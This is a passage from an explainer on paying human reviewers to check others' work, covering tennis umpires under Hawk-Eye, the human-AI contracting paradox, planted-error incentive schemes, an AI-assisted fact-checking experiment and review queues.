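In the third arrangement, the near engineer receives slightly more than 25 for matching the manager. Effort raises the chance of a match from 50% to 90%, which adds just over 10 to the expected bonus, so the near engineer works whatever the far one does. The far engineer can rely on this and works for the same bonus. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that a chain like this, running outward from the manager, is the cheapest way to guarantee effort in a team of any size.

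The fourth arrangement costs less because it uses the far engineer's report to check the near engineer. But each engineer's reason to work depends on the other's effort. If each expects the other to slack, each does better by slacking too, like the two careless reviewers in the earlier section.

When people's tasks are more similar, their work is cheaper to check, but they learn less that is new. The chain therefore leads managers to concentrate work too heavily in areas they know well. A manager can reduce this problem by occasionally giving two people the same or nearly the same task without telling them, and promising a large bonus if their results match in those cases. Everyone then has a reason to work even when their tasks are far apart. As these cases become rarer and the bonuses larger, total pay in the example approaches 40.

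An insurer that pays its analyst for agreement faces the same question of order, because the bonus depends on reviewers who act later. If the reviewers slack and repair only 40% of mistakes instead of 80%, while still preserving 95% of correct decisions, the gap in agreement falls from 22.5 points to 10.5. Effort then earns the analyst only 4.2 of the 40 bonus on average but costs 9, so an analyst who expects careless reviewers will stop working. The insurer therefore has to secure the reviewers' effort first, perhaps by auditing some of their decisions, even though the analyst handles the claim before they do.

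## Tennis umpires whose calls a machine can overturn

The insurer in the last section saw only final decisions, so it could not tell a careful analyst from a careless one whose mistakes the reviewers had fixed. Professional tennis is one of the few workplaces where researchers can tell the two apart. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) compared umpires' first calls before and after a camera system called Hawk-Eye could be used to overturn them. They first posted the study in 2024 under a different title and have since revised it.

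A tennis ball is in if it lands on or inside the line; otherwise it is out, and play stops. Line umpires make most of these calls, and a chair umpire can overrule them. Calling a ball in when it was out is a wrongful approval, and calling it out when it was in is a wrongful rejection.

From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call. After a challenge, a large screen showed the ball's path and landing point to the whole stadium, and the machine's result was final. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the umpire was right. As in Shavell's account of appeals, the person harmed by a mistake decides whether to ask for a review.

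### Reconstructing the first calls

The study covers 698 men's singles matches at 35 tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Players could challenge calls at 28 of the tournaments. At the other seven, which account for 109 of the matches, Hawk-Eye recorded where each ball landed but players could not challenge. The study leaves out clay courts, where umpires can check the mark the ball leaves.

Hawk-Eye's records give the position of each bounce but not the umpire's call, so Almog and colleagues worked out the call from what happened next. If a ball landed out and the player who hit it won the point, the umpires must have called it in. If a first serve landed in but the server then hit a second serve, they probably called it out. Separate records of challenges showed which calls the machine had reversed. Almog and colleagues checked their rules for spotting mistakes against video of 43 matches,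 and each rule was right between 86% and 98% of the time.

Umpires rarely make mistakes on easy balls. Before review, they misjudged 0.6% of all bounces, 13.9% of those within 100 mm of the line, and 32.9% of those within 20 mm. (A tennis ball is about 67 mm wide.) The analysis therefore focuses on the 16,812 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line.

Nobody measured how hard the umpires concentrated, so researchers have to infer their effort from their mistakes. An umpire who watches more closely should call fewer good balls out and fewer out balls in. One who only becomes more reluctant to call balls out will make fewer mistakes of the first kind but more of the second.

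### Fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other

The table gives error rates for balls within 100 mm of the line, calculated from the counts in the current version of the study.

| | Without review | With review, first call | With review, after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good balls called out | 15.1% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Out balls called in | 12.4% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| All close balls called wrongly | 13.9% | 12.5% | 9.0% |

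Umpires' first calls were wrong 1.4 percentage points less often when a machine could overturn them. Adjusting for distance, ball speed, score and type of match reduces the difference to 1.1 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Challenges then lowered the error rate by another 3.4 points. Players successfully challenged only 28% of the wrong calls, and the rest stood.

The mistake rate changed much more close to the line than it did overall. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, it rose by 8.6 percentage points. For balls that landed in, it fell by 4.1 points within 20 mm of the line and by 7.7 points between 20 and 40 mm, according to an earlier version of the study. Before review was introduced, umpires called "in" on 42.8% of all balls within 20 mm of the line. Under review they did so on 49.0%, although the share that actually landed in hardly changed.

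Before review was introduced, umpires called close balls out too often. About 52% of the balls that landed within 20 mm of the line were in, but umpires called only 42.8% in. The published figures imply that they wrongly called about 40% of the in balls out, but only about 25% of the out balls in. Under review, umpires called more close balls in, which removed most of this imbalance.

For shots other than serves, the mistake rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 2.3 percentage points, or 17%, while for serves it did not change. Umpires may have less room to improve on serves by paying closer attention, because serves average about 150 km/h, compared with 83 km/h for other shots. But the two estimates are too imprecise to establish that the effect differs between serves and other shots. In the earlier version, mistakes on serves within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points, from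 a base of about 32%, so review seems to have made umpires' first decisions worse on the hardest calls.

### Why wrongly stopping play is worse

The two kinds of mistake are not equally easy to put right. If the umpires call an out ball in and a player challenges successfully, the challenger usually wins the point. This is almost what would have happened if the call had been right. (A first serve is an exception, because the server gets a second one.)

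If an umpire calls a good ball out, the call stops the rally, and nobody can restart it from the same position. The chair umpire has to judge whether the call affected the opponent's chance of returning the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. A player who was about to win the rally may have to replay the point, and either decision may anger one of the players.

An umpire who wants to avoid such scenes should call a doubtful ball in. If wrongly stopping play is 1.5 times as bad for the umpire as wrongly letting it continue, the umpire should call a ball out only when the probability that it was out is above 60%, rather than 50%.

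Umpires also adjusted during matches. They became more likely to call the next close balls in after the machine reversed an out call, and less likely after it reversed an in call. The response to a reversed out call was stronger in the study's main specification, as expected if those reversals are more unpleasant.

Learning could also explain much of this pattern. An umpire who sees on the screen that too many of their "out" calls are wrong has reason to make fewer of them, even if they do not mind the embarrassment. Almog and colleagues say their data cannot separate learning from shame, concern for reputation or a wish to avoid arguments.

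### An estimate that umpires cared 37% more

The earlier version tried to measure the umpires' costs with a model of limited attention, which economists call rational inattention. In this model, the umpire chooses how closely to watch, and attention takes more effort the more it reduces uncertainty about where the ball landed. A correct call is worth 1 to the umpire, an uncorrected mistake is worth 0, and a mistake the machine corrects is worth 1 + c, where c is a penalty for being overruled.

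If c is zero, the umpire is as happy to be corrected as to be right, and has every reason to rely on the machine. If c is below −1, being corrected is worse than letting the mistake stand. When the machine corrects a share η of mistakes, a mistake costs the umpire on average

(1 − η) + η × (−c).

This matches the trial judge's average cost of an error in Chopard and colleagues' model, with −c as the cost of being reversed.

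The size of the average cost can be estimated from how informative the calls are. In the model, an umpire for whom a mistake costs more pays more attention, until

(chance the ball was good after an in call) / (chance it was good after an out call) = e^(cost of calling a good ball out / κ),

where κ is the price of attention. A matching equation covers the cost of calling an out ball in. Without review, the cost of a mistake is 1 by definition, so the calls reveal κ. The model assumes that review does not change κ, so the calls made under review then reveal the new cost.

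The earlier version estimated c at −1.374 for calling a good ball out, and Almog and colleagues concluded that umpires cared 37% more about this mistake once the machine could overrule them. For calling an out ball in, the estimate was −0.903, which was not clearly different from the cost before review.

The current version contains neither the model nor the 37% figure. Even in the earlier version, the figure applied only to mistakes that the machine corrected. According to that version, the machine corrected 45% of wrong "out" calls, so the average cost of a wrong "out" call rose by only about 17%.

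Some of the inputs were also doubtful. According to the current counts, review corrected 22% of these mistakes rather than 45%. The earlier version also gave the chance that a ball called in was good as 84.9%, but the correct figure is 89.2%. According to the counts, 84.9% is the share of good balls that umpires called in.

The same equation can be applied to the current counts. Without review, the ball was good on 89.2% of in calls and 17.2% of out calls, a ratio of 5.18. With review, the figures were 88.3% and 13.4%, a ratio of 6.60. Since κ is the same in both periods, the new cost is ln 6.60 / ln 5.18, or 1.15. Calling a good ball out became about 15% more costly on average, while calling an out ball in became about 2% less costly. These changes are in the same direction as the earlier result, but the estimated penalty for being overruled depends heavily on how many mistakes the machine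 corrects. If it corrects 22% of them, each correction must account for more of the change, and the estimate rises from 37% to 68%.

### Did the umpires leave the work to the machine?

Umpires' first calls show little sign of free-riding, even though the later reviewer, Hawk-Eye, is far more accurate than they are. With controls, their mistake rate fell by an estimated 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5. The rate would have had to rise by 3.4 points to cancel out the benefit of the challenges.

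Whether the umpires tried harder is less clear. The earlier version compared how sharply their calls changed from out to in as balls landed further inside the line, and found little difference between the periods. For the closest balls, umpires seem to have moved the point at which they called a ball out, without seeing the ball any better. The drop in mistakes on balls further from the line could reflect closer attention or other changes over the same years.

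Baseball shows a similar pattern. When a batter lets a pitch pass, the home-plate umpire calls it a strike if it crossed a zone above home plate and a ball if it missed. Since 2026, players in Major League Baseball have been able to challenge these calls, and a camera system determines the final call. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.1 million pitches that batters let pass from 2015 to 2026. They estimated separately where umpires placed the edge of the zone and how sharply their calls changed from strike to ball there.

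The edge moved inwards in 2026 by more than earlier trends predicted, but its sharpness stayed close to the trend. Among fastballs near the edge, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of those outside the zone, compared with an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons. They called balls on 15.4% of those inside it, almost exactly as before. The league also introduced a new definition of the zone in 2026, so review may not be the only cause.

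Lee and colleagues also found that umpires adjusted after the machine overturned a call, mainly at the edge where they had made the mistake. The adjustment was no longer detectable by the start of their next game. In tennis, by contrast, the shift towards calling balls in took more than a year to appear in full. This suggests that umpires made a lasting change in how they judged close balls, in addition to any reaction to the latest reversal.

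*The Effects of Real-Time Feedback on Effort and Performance* (Margolin, Reimer and Schaupp, 2025) studied professional football referees who received feedback during matches. It found some evidence that experienced referees made less effort, but their first decisions were no worse, and their final decisions improved because the feedback let them correct mistakes. Inexperienced referees worked harder but made worse first decisions, and the corrections only offset this decline. Less effort doesn't always mean worse decisions, so tennis umpires' mistakes may not be a reliable measure of their effort.

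The tennis comparison also has weaknesses. Review was not randomly assigned to tournaments, and nearly all the tournaments without it came earlier. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appear in both periods, the shift towards calling balls in was still sizable but less precisely estimated. However, they found that the pool of umpires, their training and their instructions had not changed substantially.

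Conditions in tennis are unusually good for keeping first reviewers careful. Thousands of spectators see a reversal seconds after the call, and that publicity seems to have been enough without formal penalties, since officials did not use Hawk-Eye's data to grade umpires during the first couple of years. The umpires were also trained specialists, and they could not count on being corrected, because nearly three quarters of their mistakes near the line stood. If a supervisor at the insurer quietly corrected every bad draft, the clerk would have less to fear from a mistake, could rely more on the supervisor, and might never learn which drafts had been wrong.

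### What it costs to overturn a call

The machine corrected a smaller share of good balls called out (22%) than of out balls called in (34%), but umpires had also become less likely to call good balls out. A forecast that used these correction rates but assumed umpires' error rates would stay the same would have predicted that 11.9% of good balls and 8.2% of out balls would end with the wrong call. The actual figures were 9.2% and 8.8%.

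A mistake can do harm even when it is corrected, as the replayed points show. Almog and colleagues give the example of an insurer that reverses a wrongful refusal, where the claimant gets the money but has still had to wait for it. Suppose that an uncorrected mistake does the tournament 1 unit of harm. On out balls, review then reduces the total harm only if a corrected mistake does less than 0.8 units, because umpires made more of these mistakes when their calls could be reviewed. On good balls, review reduces the total harm even if a corrected mistake does twice as much harm as an uncorrected one. In the current version of the study, Almog and colleagues derive general conditions of this kind and note that review can be worthwhile overall without reducing the harm from each type of error.

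Stopping play is itself a cost, which is why football does not correct every probable mistake. Its video assistant referees watch each match on screen and may alert the referee only to a "clear and obvious error" in a few kinds of incident, such as goals and penalties. Mungan (2025), in *Optimal Real-Time Review Standards*, asks when they should step in. Write π for the chance that the referee's decision is right, and p for the chance that the referee will keep it after an alert. Leaving a wrong decision in place costs C₁, overturning a right one costs C₀, and an alert costs K in delay. An alert is worthwhile if

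(1 − p) × [(1 − π) × C₁ − π × C₀] > K.

With no delay, this is again the decision cutoff, and the referee's stubbornness doesn't affect it. Mungan argues that the two errors are equally harmful in football, because whatever one team unjustly gains the other loses. The video team should then step in whenever a mistake is more likely than not. Any harm from delay raises that threshold. If each error does 10 units of harm, a delay does 4, and the referee always accepts the correction, the video team should step in only when the chance of a mistake is above 70%. If the referee would reject half of all corrections, the chance has to be above 90%.

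The standard should fall when more is at stake. Suppose a referee misses a possible penalty for one team, and the other team scores before play stops. If this doubles the cost of an error to 20, the video team should step in at 60% instead of 70%, again assuming the referee accepts the correction. Mungan notes that this may seem counterintuitive because an alert could now cancel a goal.

Tennis has less need for such a standard. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm according to its makers, so its rulings are rarely uncertain, and the limit on failed challenges keeps stoppages down. Players have to decide whether a call is doubtful enough to risk a challenge. In baseball, each team starts with two challenges and keeps those that succeed. The machine overturned 53.6% of the calls that players challenged in 2026, but players did not challenge many other wrong calls.

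Mungan also considers police stops, which someone could one day review live through an officer's body camera. Interrupting the officer could make other enforcement less effective. One error may also do much more harm than the other, so the argument for treating them equally no longer applies. Later remedies can partly compensate for a wrongful stop, which reduces the benefit of correcting it on the spot.

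Mungan's model starts after the referee has made a decision, so it leaves out how the standard for overturning that decision affects the referee's effort. A stricter standard lets more mistakes stand. The referee might then try harder because the video team is less likely to correct a mistake, or try less because there is less risk of being overturned.

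## Paying a person to check a system that is usually right

In many offices, a person now checks a machine's work. An insurer's clerk, for example, reads drafts written by software. If the software rarely makes mistakes, an insurer that sees only results will pay a clerk who signs every draft unread almost as much as one who reads every file.

The more reliable an AI system becomes, the more an employer has to pay to keep a person checking it, and at some point the employer may reasonably give up on having it checked. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025.

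### The bonus that makes checking worthwhile

Suppose the software works out how much the insurer owes on each claim, and its figure is wrong with probability p. Checking a figure costs the clerk c in effort. A clerk who checks a wrong figure finds and corrects the error with probability d. The insurer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus b for each claim that ends with the right figure.

A clerk who doesn't check earns the bonus with probability 1 − p. Checking raises this to 1 − p + pd, so it is worth pd × b to the clerk. The clerk therefore checks only if

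b ≥ c / (pd).

This is the effort cutoff from the two-checker model, applied to a check that is all or nothing. If c and d are both 1 and the software gets 5% of figures wrong, the bonus has to be at least 20. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the minimum rises to 200. The insurer pays the bonus on every correct claim, so its average payment rises from 20 to 200, although the work still costs the clerk 1. A clerk who never opened a file would receive 199 on average.

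Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove this more generally in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results and workers are indifferent to risk, the average payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Auditing a random sample of results doesn't help, because the bonus for each audited result must be correspondingly larger.

A clerk who is paid a bonus for correct results loses the same amount by missing a wrong figure as by changing a right one, and so should overrule the software only when it is more likely wrong than right. The bonus therefore does not by itself encourage wrongful rejections. If wrongful approvals cost the insurer more than wrongful rejections, this rule is too lenient.

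### When the employer gives up on checking

Suppose an escaped error costs the insurer L. Without a check, the insurer loses pL per claim on average. If it could observe effort, it would pay the clerk 1 to check whenever pL was greater than 1, which at an error rate of 5% means L above 20. When it can pay only for results, a perfect check costs it 1/p, so checking is worthwhile only if L is above 1/p², which is 400 at the same error rate.

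At an error rate of 0.5%, the two thresholds are 200 and 40,000. Cutting the software's error rate tenfold raises the second threshold a hundredfold. For any L between the two thresholds, the insurer gives up a check that would have been worth the effort. The range is wider if checks are unreliable. If a check finds only half of all errors, the upper threshold rises to about 160,000.

The insurer could also do without the software. Suppose working out a claim by hand costs the clerk 30 and always gives the right figure. A bonus of 30 is then enough, because a clerk who does no work has no figure to submit. The table gives the insurer's average cost per claim when L is 10,000.

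| Software's error rate | Software with paid checking | Software alone | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 500 | Software with checking, 20 |
| 2% | 50 | 200 | By hand, 30 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 50 | By hand, 30 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | Software alone, 10 |

If the software's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the insurer's cost per claim rises from 20 to 30, so it would rather have kept the worse software. The insurer gains from the improvement only if the error rate falls below 0.2%, because it can then use the software unchecked for less than 20 per claim.

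The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research lists three responses: limiting the use of advanced AI, relying on AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had reached a related conclusion in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an employer who wants a worker's effort invests less in making the AI reliable and is more likely to let the worker make the decision.

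### Fines and pay by the batch

Bonuses are expensive here because the clerk would earn most of them even without checking. The insurer could instead pay a flat wage of 1 per claim and fine the clerk 200 for each missed error. At an error rate of 0.5%, a clerk who didn't check would pay an average of 1 per claim in fines, as much as checking costs, while a clerk who caught every error would pay no fines. The paradox therefore depends on a limit on fines. A fine of 200 is the wage for 200 claims, and Yin and colleagues, like most economists who study such contracts, assume that pay can't be negative. Fining only missed errors would also encourage wrongful rejections, since a clerk could avoid every fine by rejecting every claim.

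Another option is to pay the clerk for a whole batch of claims, and only if every figure in it is right. At an error rate of 0.5%, a clerk who signs 100 claims unread has a 61% chance of a perfect batch. A payment of 254 per batch, or about 2.5 per claim instead of 200, is enough to make checking worthwhile.

But if the error rate falls to 0.05%, the payment rises to about 20 per claim. Yin and colleagues show that, for a given number of tasks, no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this growth as errors become rarer. Larger batches would keep the cost down, but a careful clerk who missed one error would lose all pay for the batch. The insurer would also have to learn whether every figure was right, which is what it hired the clerk to find out.

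### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random share ρ of tasks, where it already knows the right answer, and pays a bonus each time the worker corrects one. The worker can't tell which tasks these are. Checking is then worthwhile if

b ≥ c / (ρd),

and the AI's own error rate no longer matters. If the insurer plants errors in 5% of claims, a bonus of 20 is enough however good the software becomes.

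The insurer pays 20 on only 5% of claims, so the average payment is 1 per claim. Most of the saving comes from no longer paying the clerk for figures that were already right. If the insurer planted errors in only 0.5% of claims and paid 200 for each, the average would still be 1.

When workers can choose how much effort to make, the bonus also determines how thorough they are. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a worker who makes an effort e finds an error with probability e, at a cost of e²/2. A worker who is indifferent to risk then chooses e = ρb, where ρ is the share of tasks with planted errors and b is the bonus for finding one. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16, the worker finds 80% of errors.

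Planting errors means preparing the tasks, stopping any missed errors before they do harm, and paying the worker for time spent on work with no other use. Yin and colleagues calculate the best rate of planted errors for an employer who wants the most precise statistical estimate from a fixed budget. If each task carries a flat payment of 1 and the bonus is 10, their formula gives a rate of about 9%, ignoring the cost of preparing the tasks. In simulations with survey and protein data, their full method, which also chooses which tasks to send to people, cost 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision. The workers were simulated to follow the model, so these figures don't show how real people would respond.

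The model also assumes that a checker never spoils a correct answer, so it leaves out wrongful rejections. This matters most when a task has only two possible answers, such as whether to pay a claim. A clerk could then collect every bonus by reversing every draft without reading it. The insurer could prevent this by also using drafts it knows to be right in another 5% of cases and paying 20 for each one the clerk leaves unchanged. Signing everything or reversing everything would then earn the clerk an average of 1 per draft. Checking would earn 2 at a cost of 1, which leaves the same net gain, so a bonus slightly above 20 would make checking the best choice. Average pay would double to about 2.

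Planted errors can also make an honest clerk too strict, because they make bad drafts more common. Suppose 0.5% of real drafts are bad, and the clerk notices a warning sign that is ten times as likely in a bad draft as in a good one. A real draft with this sign has about a 5% chance of being bad. If a wrongful approval is nine times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, the clerk should reject a draft only when its chance of being bad is above 10%, so this draft should pass. If errors are planted in another 5% of drafts, the chance that a draft with this sign is bad rises to 37%, and the clerk rejects it. Nineteen out of 20 real drafts rejected for this reason would be good.

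To offset this effect, the clerk would have to lose about 1.3 times as much from rejecting a good draft as from approving a bad one, even though the insurer loses only a ninth as much from the first mistake as from the second. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or the clerk will learn to look only for the planted kind.

### Paying for objections

An insurer that doesn't want to plant errors could pay the clerk for finding and documenting real ones. At an error rate of 0.5%, a bonus of 200 for each confirmed error again costs 1 per claim on average. But the bonuses become very irregular as the software improves. At an error rate of 0.05%, a clerk who checks 50 claims a day would earn a bonus of 2,000 about once every 40 working days, and would have a 37% chance of getting nothing in that time. With errors planted in 5% of claims, the same clerk would earn two or three bonuses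 of 20 every day.

Paying for objections creates a stronger temptation to reject good items. If the insurer paid for every objection, the clerk would object to everything. Even if it paid only for confirmed errors, a clerk who objected to all 200 claims without reading them would expect to collect the same 200 in payments as one who checked them all, and someone else would have to sort through 199 false objections. Asking the clerk to document each objection helps, because it is hard to find the invoice that contradicts a figure without reading the file.

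The insurer could also charge the clerk for failed objections. A charge of just over 1 would make checking more profitable than objecting to everything. But a clerk who stands to gain 200 and lose 1 should still object whenever the chance of an error is above 0.5%. The charge would have to be about 22 for the clerk to object only when that chance is above 10%.

### Checking only where errors are likely

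Making checks easier also reduces the bonus, as Cachon notes in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. But halving the effort of a check only halves the bonus, so checks would have to take a tenth of the effort to offset a tenfold fall in the error rate.

Knowing where the errors are may help more. The summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the software is wrong on 0.5% of claims overall, but all its errors occur in a recognisable 5% of claims, such as those with handwritten invoices. The error rate among these is 10%, so a bonus of 10 is enough to make checking worthwhile. Since the clerk sees only one claim in 20, the average payment falls from 200 to 0.5 per claim. The clerk also cannot introduce errors into the other 95%.

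### A fact-checking experiment

An AI system's confidence can show which cases are likely to contain errors. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this in an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they could see a link to a Google search and an estimate of the probability that the statement was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

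In July 2024, 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements each. That September, a second group of 2,000 judged 40 each, eight under each of five ways of dividing the work. Participants earned 35 cents for every correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy. This is the kind of contract that Bastani and Cachon criticise. When the AI's confidence was 95%, a perfect check could add only 1.75 cents to the expected bonus, compared with 17.5 cents when its confidence was 50%.

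Participants responded as the bonus condition predicts, though less strongly. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave even odds, but they still checked. In the first group, people spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement and reported using outside sources for 64% of them. They were right 73.5% of the time. If they had copied the AI, they would have been right 73.3% of the time and earned nearly identical bonuses.

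The next table shows the results from the second group. The times are averages over all statements, counting zero for those the AI decided.

| Who decides | What people see of the AI's prediction | Correct | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | – | 73.3% | 0 |
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything | The exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
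| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Nothing | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide whenever it rated a statement below 33% or above 69% likely to be true, and sent the rest to people along with its prediction. This was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases made no significant difference.

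When people had the final say on every statement, they did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overruled it too often when it was confident. For example, people who saw a probability of 81% were right 78% of the time, but would have been right 81% of the time if they had copied the AI. With only two possible answers, this can happen only if people overturn more right predictions than wrong ones. The assumption that checkers never overturn a correct answer is therefore unrealistic, at least for untrained people.

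Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of these mistakes to overconfidence. They estimate that accuracy would rise by 1.7 percentage points if people gave the right weight to their own information, but by only 0.1 points if they did the same for the AI's. Reduced effort did less harm, making people's own judgement clearly less accurate only on the small group of statements that the AI rated as probably false.

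Professionals may make a different mistake. In an earlier study of hundreds of radiologists by Moehring and other colleagues, participants were on average no more accurate with an AI tool than without it, even though the tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them. According to Wharton Human AI Research, the radiologists gave the tool's predictions too little weight and overlooked that it often used the same information they did. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

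A larger bonus might make people check more carefully, but it wouldn't necessarily correct either mistake, and people who worked harder might become even more confident in overruling the AI. The experiment didn't test this, because every participant had the same pay scheme. Agarwal and colleagues leave the joint design of pay and AI assistance to future research.

In the 2026 revision, the researchers also estimated what would happen with a better AI, assuming people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right on 86.4% of statements. Giving people the final say on every statement would lower this to 83.0%. The best division of labour would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. When the researchers examined 20 statements that Sol had supposedly got wrong, they found that the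 official answer was incorrect or ambiguous for 12.

The experiment treated the two errors as equally bad, so the best division would be different if one were worse. If passing a false statement were nine times as bad as blocking a true one, a statement should pass only if its chance of being false was below 10%. An AI that was 80% sure a statement was true should then not pass it alone. Whether a person should check it first would depend on how often people pass false statements and how often they block true ones, which an average accuracy rate doesn't show.

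## Human reviewers with a queue of AI output waiting

The checks in the last section took the clerk a fixed amount of effort. In a busy office, much of the drawback of checking is that other claims have to wait while the clerk reads. AI makes the wait longer because it can produce drafts faster than people can review them.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the basic limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time the reviewers have. If 100 drafts arrive each day, each needs 6 minutes, and a clerk has 480 minutes, the clerk can review only 80 properly. Either 20 drafts go unread or some get less than 6 minutes. A model must assign a value to the clerk's time to predict which drafts the clerk will neglect.

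### The price of a minute

In the two-checker model, effort had a fixed price w. Bartolucci and Vivo replace it with θ, the cost of the delay that one more minute of checking imposes on the rest of the queue. The effort cutoff becomes

θ / (κK),

where K is the cost of an escaped error and κ measures how productive the checking is. Doubling θ doubles the cutoff, and doubling K halves it. When θ doubles, the reviewer also spends less time on drafts that are still worth checking, and twice as many of their errors escape.

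A longer queue therefore reduces checking most for the error that costs the reviewer least. When a wrongful payment cost the clerk 100 and a wrongful refusal 10, the cutoffs were 1% and 10%. If a longer queue doubles the value of the clerk's time, they rise to 2% and 20%. With 20% of each kind of draft wrong, as before, the clerk still catches nine out of ten wrongful payments but stops reading refusals.

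### Two rounds of the loop

The price of time depends on the queue, and the queue depends on how much the clerk checks. Suppose drafts arrive at random, one an hour on average. Write τ for the average time the clerk spends on a draft, in hours, and q for the average of that time squared. A standard formula from queueing theory gives an average wait of q / (2(1 − τ)) hours, which grows without limit as τ approaches 1 and the clerk runs out of spare time. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate θ from how much the wait rises when τ rises slightly. Here that gives

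θ = c × q / (2(1 − τ)²),

where c is the cost of delaying one draft by a minute.

Suppose c is 1 and an escaped error costs 250. Each draft takes 30 minutes of work plus any checking, and every 3 minutes of checking halves the remaining risk of error. Half of the drafts are unusual, with a 20% risk of error, and half are routine, with a 1.5% risk. At first, a draft arrives every 75 minutes, and a minute of the clerk's time is worth about 0.5. Then the insurer's software gets faster, and a draft arrives every hour.

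| | θ the clerk acts on | Effort cutoff | Checking per unusual draft | Checking per routine draft | Average wait | θ that results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.50 | 0.9% | 13.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.52 |
| Round 2 | 1.52 | 2.6% | 8.8 minutes | 0 | 23 minutes | 0.92 |
| Equilibrium | 1.03 | 1.8% | 10.4 minutes | 0 | 26 minutes | 1.03 |

In round 1, the clerk checks as carefully as before, and the longer queue triples θ, the value of a minute. In round 2, the clerk responds by leaving routine drafts unread and spending less time on unusual ones. The queue shortens, so θ falls to 0.92, which justifies a little more checking. The swings get smaller until θ settles at 1.03. This is a fixed point, because when a minute is worth 1.03, the clerk does just enough checking to produce a queue that makes a minute worth 1.03.

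The number of drafts has grown by a quarter, but the cost of a minute spent checking has doubled, and the share of drafts that go out with an error has risen from 0.9% to 1.6%. If the full cost is 1 for a minute's delay and 250 for an escaped error, checking less is the right response until the insurer hires another clerk, not a sign of carelessness. The result is much worse if the clerk answers for the backlog but not for the errors. A clerk who bore the whole cost of delay and a tenth of the cost of errors would settle at a cutoff of about 10%.

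Bartolucci and Vivo's formula probably understates θ because it holds q fixed, although a longer check raises both q and τ. Counting both effects would raise the cutoff in this example from 1.8% to 3.8%.

### When a skipped check comes back as work

So far, escaped errors have cost money but taken none of the clerk's time. In Bartolucci and Vivo's full model, these errors return to the same team as rework. In the example, the last minute spent checking an unusual draft lowers the risk of an escaped error by about 0.4 percentage points. If an escaped error took more than about four hours to fix, skipping that minute would create more than a minute of rework on average.

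Less checking can then lead to more rework, a longer queue, a higher θ and even less checking. Bartolucci and Vivo note that there can be several equilibria, and that the more congested ones have higher cutoffs. They report the least congested one, which a team would reach if it started with little work waiting. After a rush, a team might stay in a more congested one, but the model doesn't describe how teams move between equilibria.

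In their numerical example, risky drafts become more common, which raises θ from 0.43 to 1.32 and the cutoff from 11% to 33%. A reviewer would check a draft with a 25% risk of error before the change but pass it unread afterwards, so reviewers check less when more drafts need checking. The higher cutoff is also almost exactly the risk at which skipping a minute of checking stops saving time on average.

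Rework also makes waiting times less predictable and often longer. In another of their examples, a task takes about an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI. With AI it usually takes 30 minutes, but it takes much longer in the 15% of cases where an error escapes. If a task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because one long repair delays every task behind it. AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than 76% of the time without it.

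### Adjusting to the queue, or leaving it

An organisation can account for delay in its rules instead of leaving each reviewer to weigh it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose this for social media. Facebook, for example, had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. Their algorithm sends a post to a human only if the expected harm from relying on the AI's judgement outweighs the delay that another review would cause. It estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. With a fixed risk threshold, the queue overflows at busy times and reviewers can have too little to do at quiet ones.

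Bartolucci and Vivo point out that when the threshold for review is predictable, someone who learns which cases get little review can aim just below it, as a fraudster might by making a claim look routine. They suggest adding some random checks.

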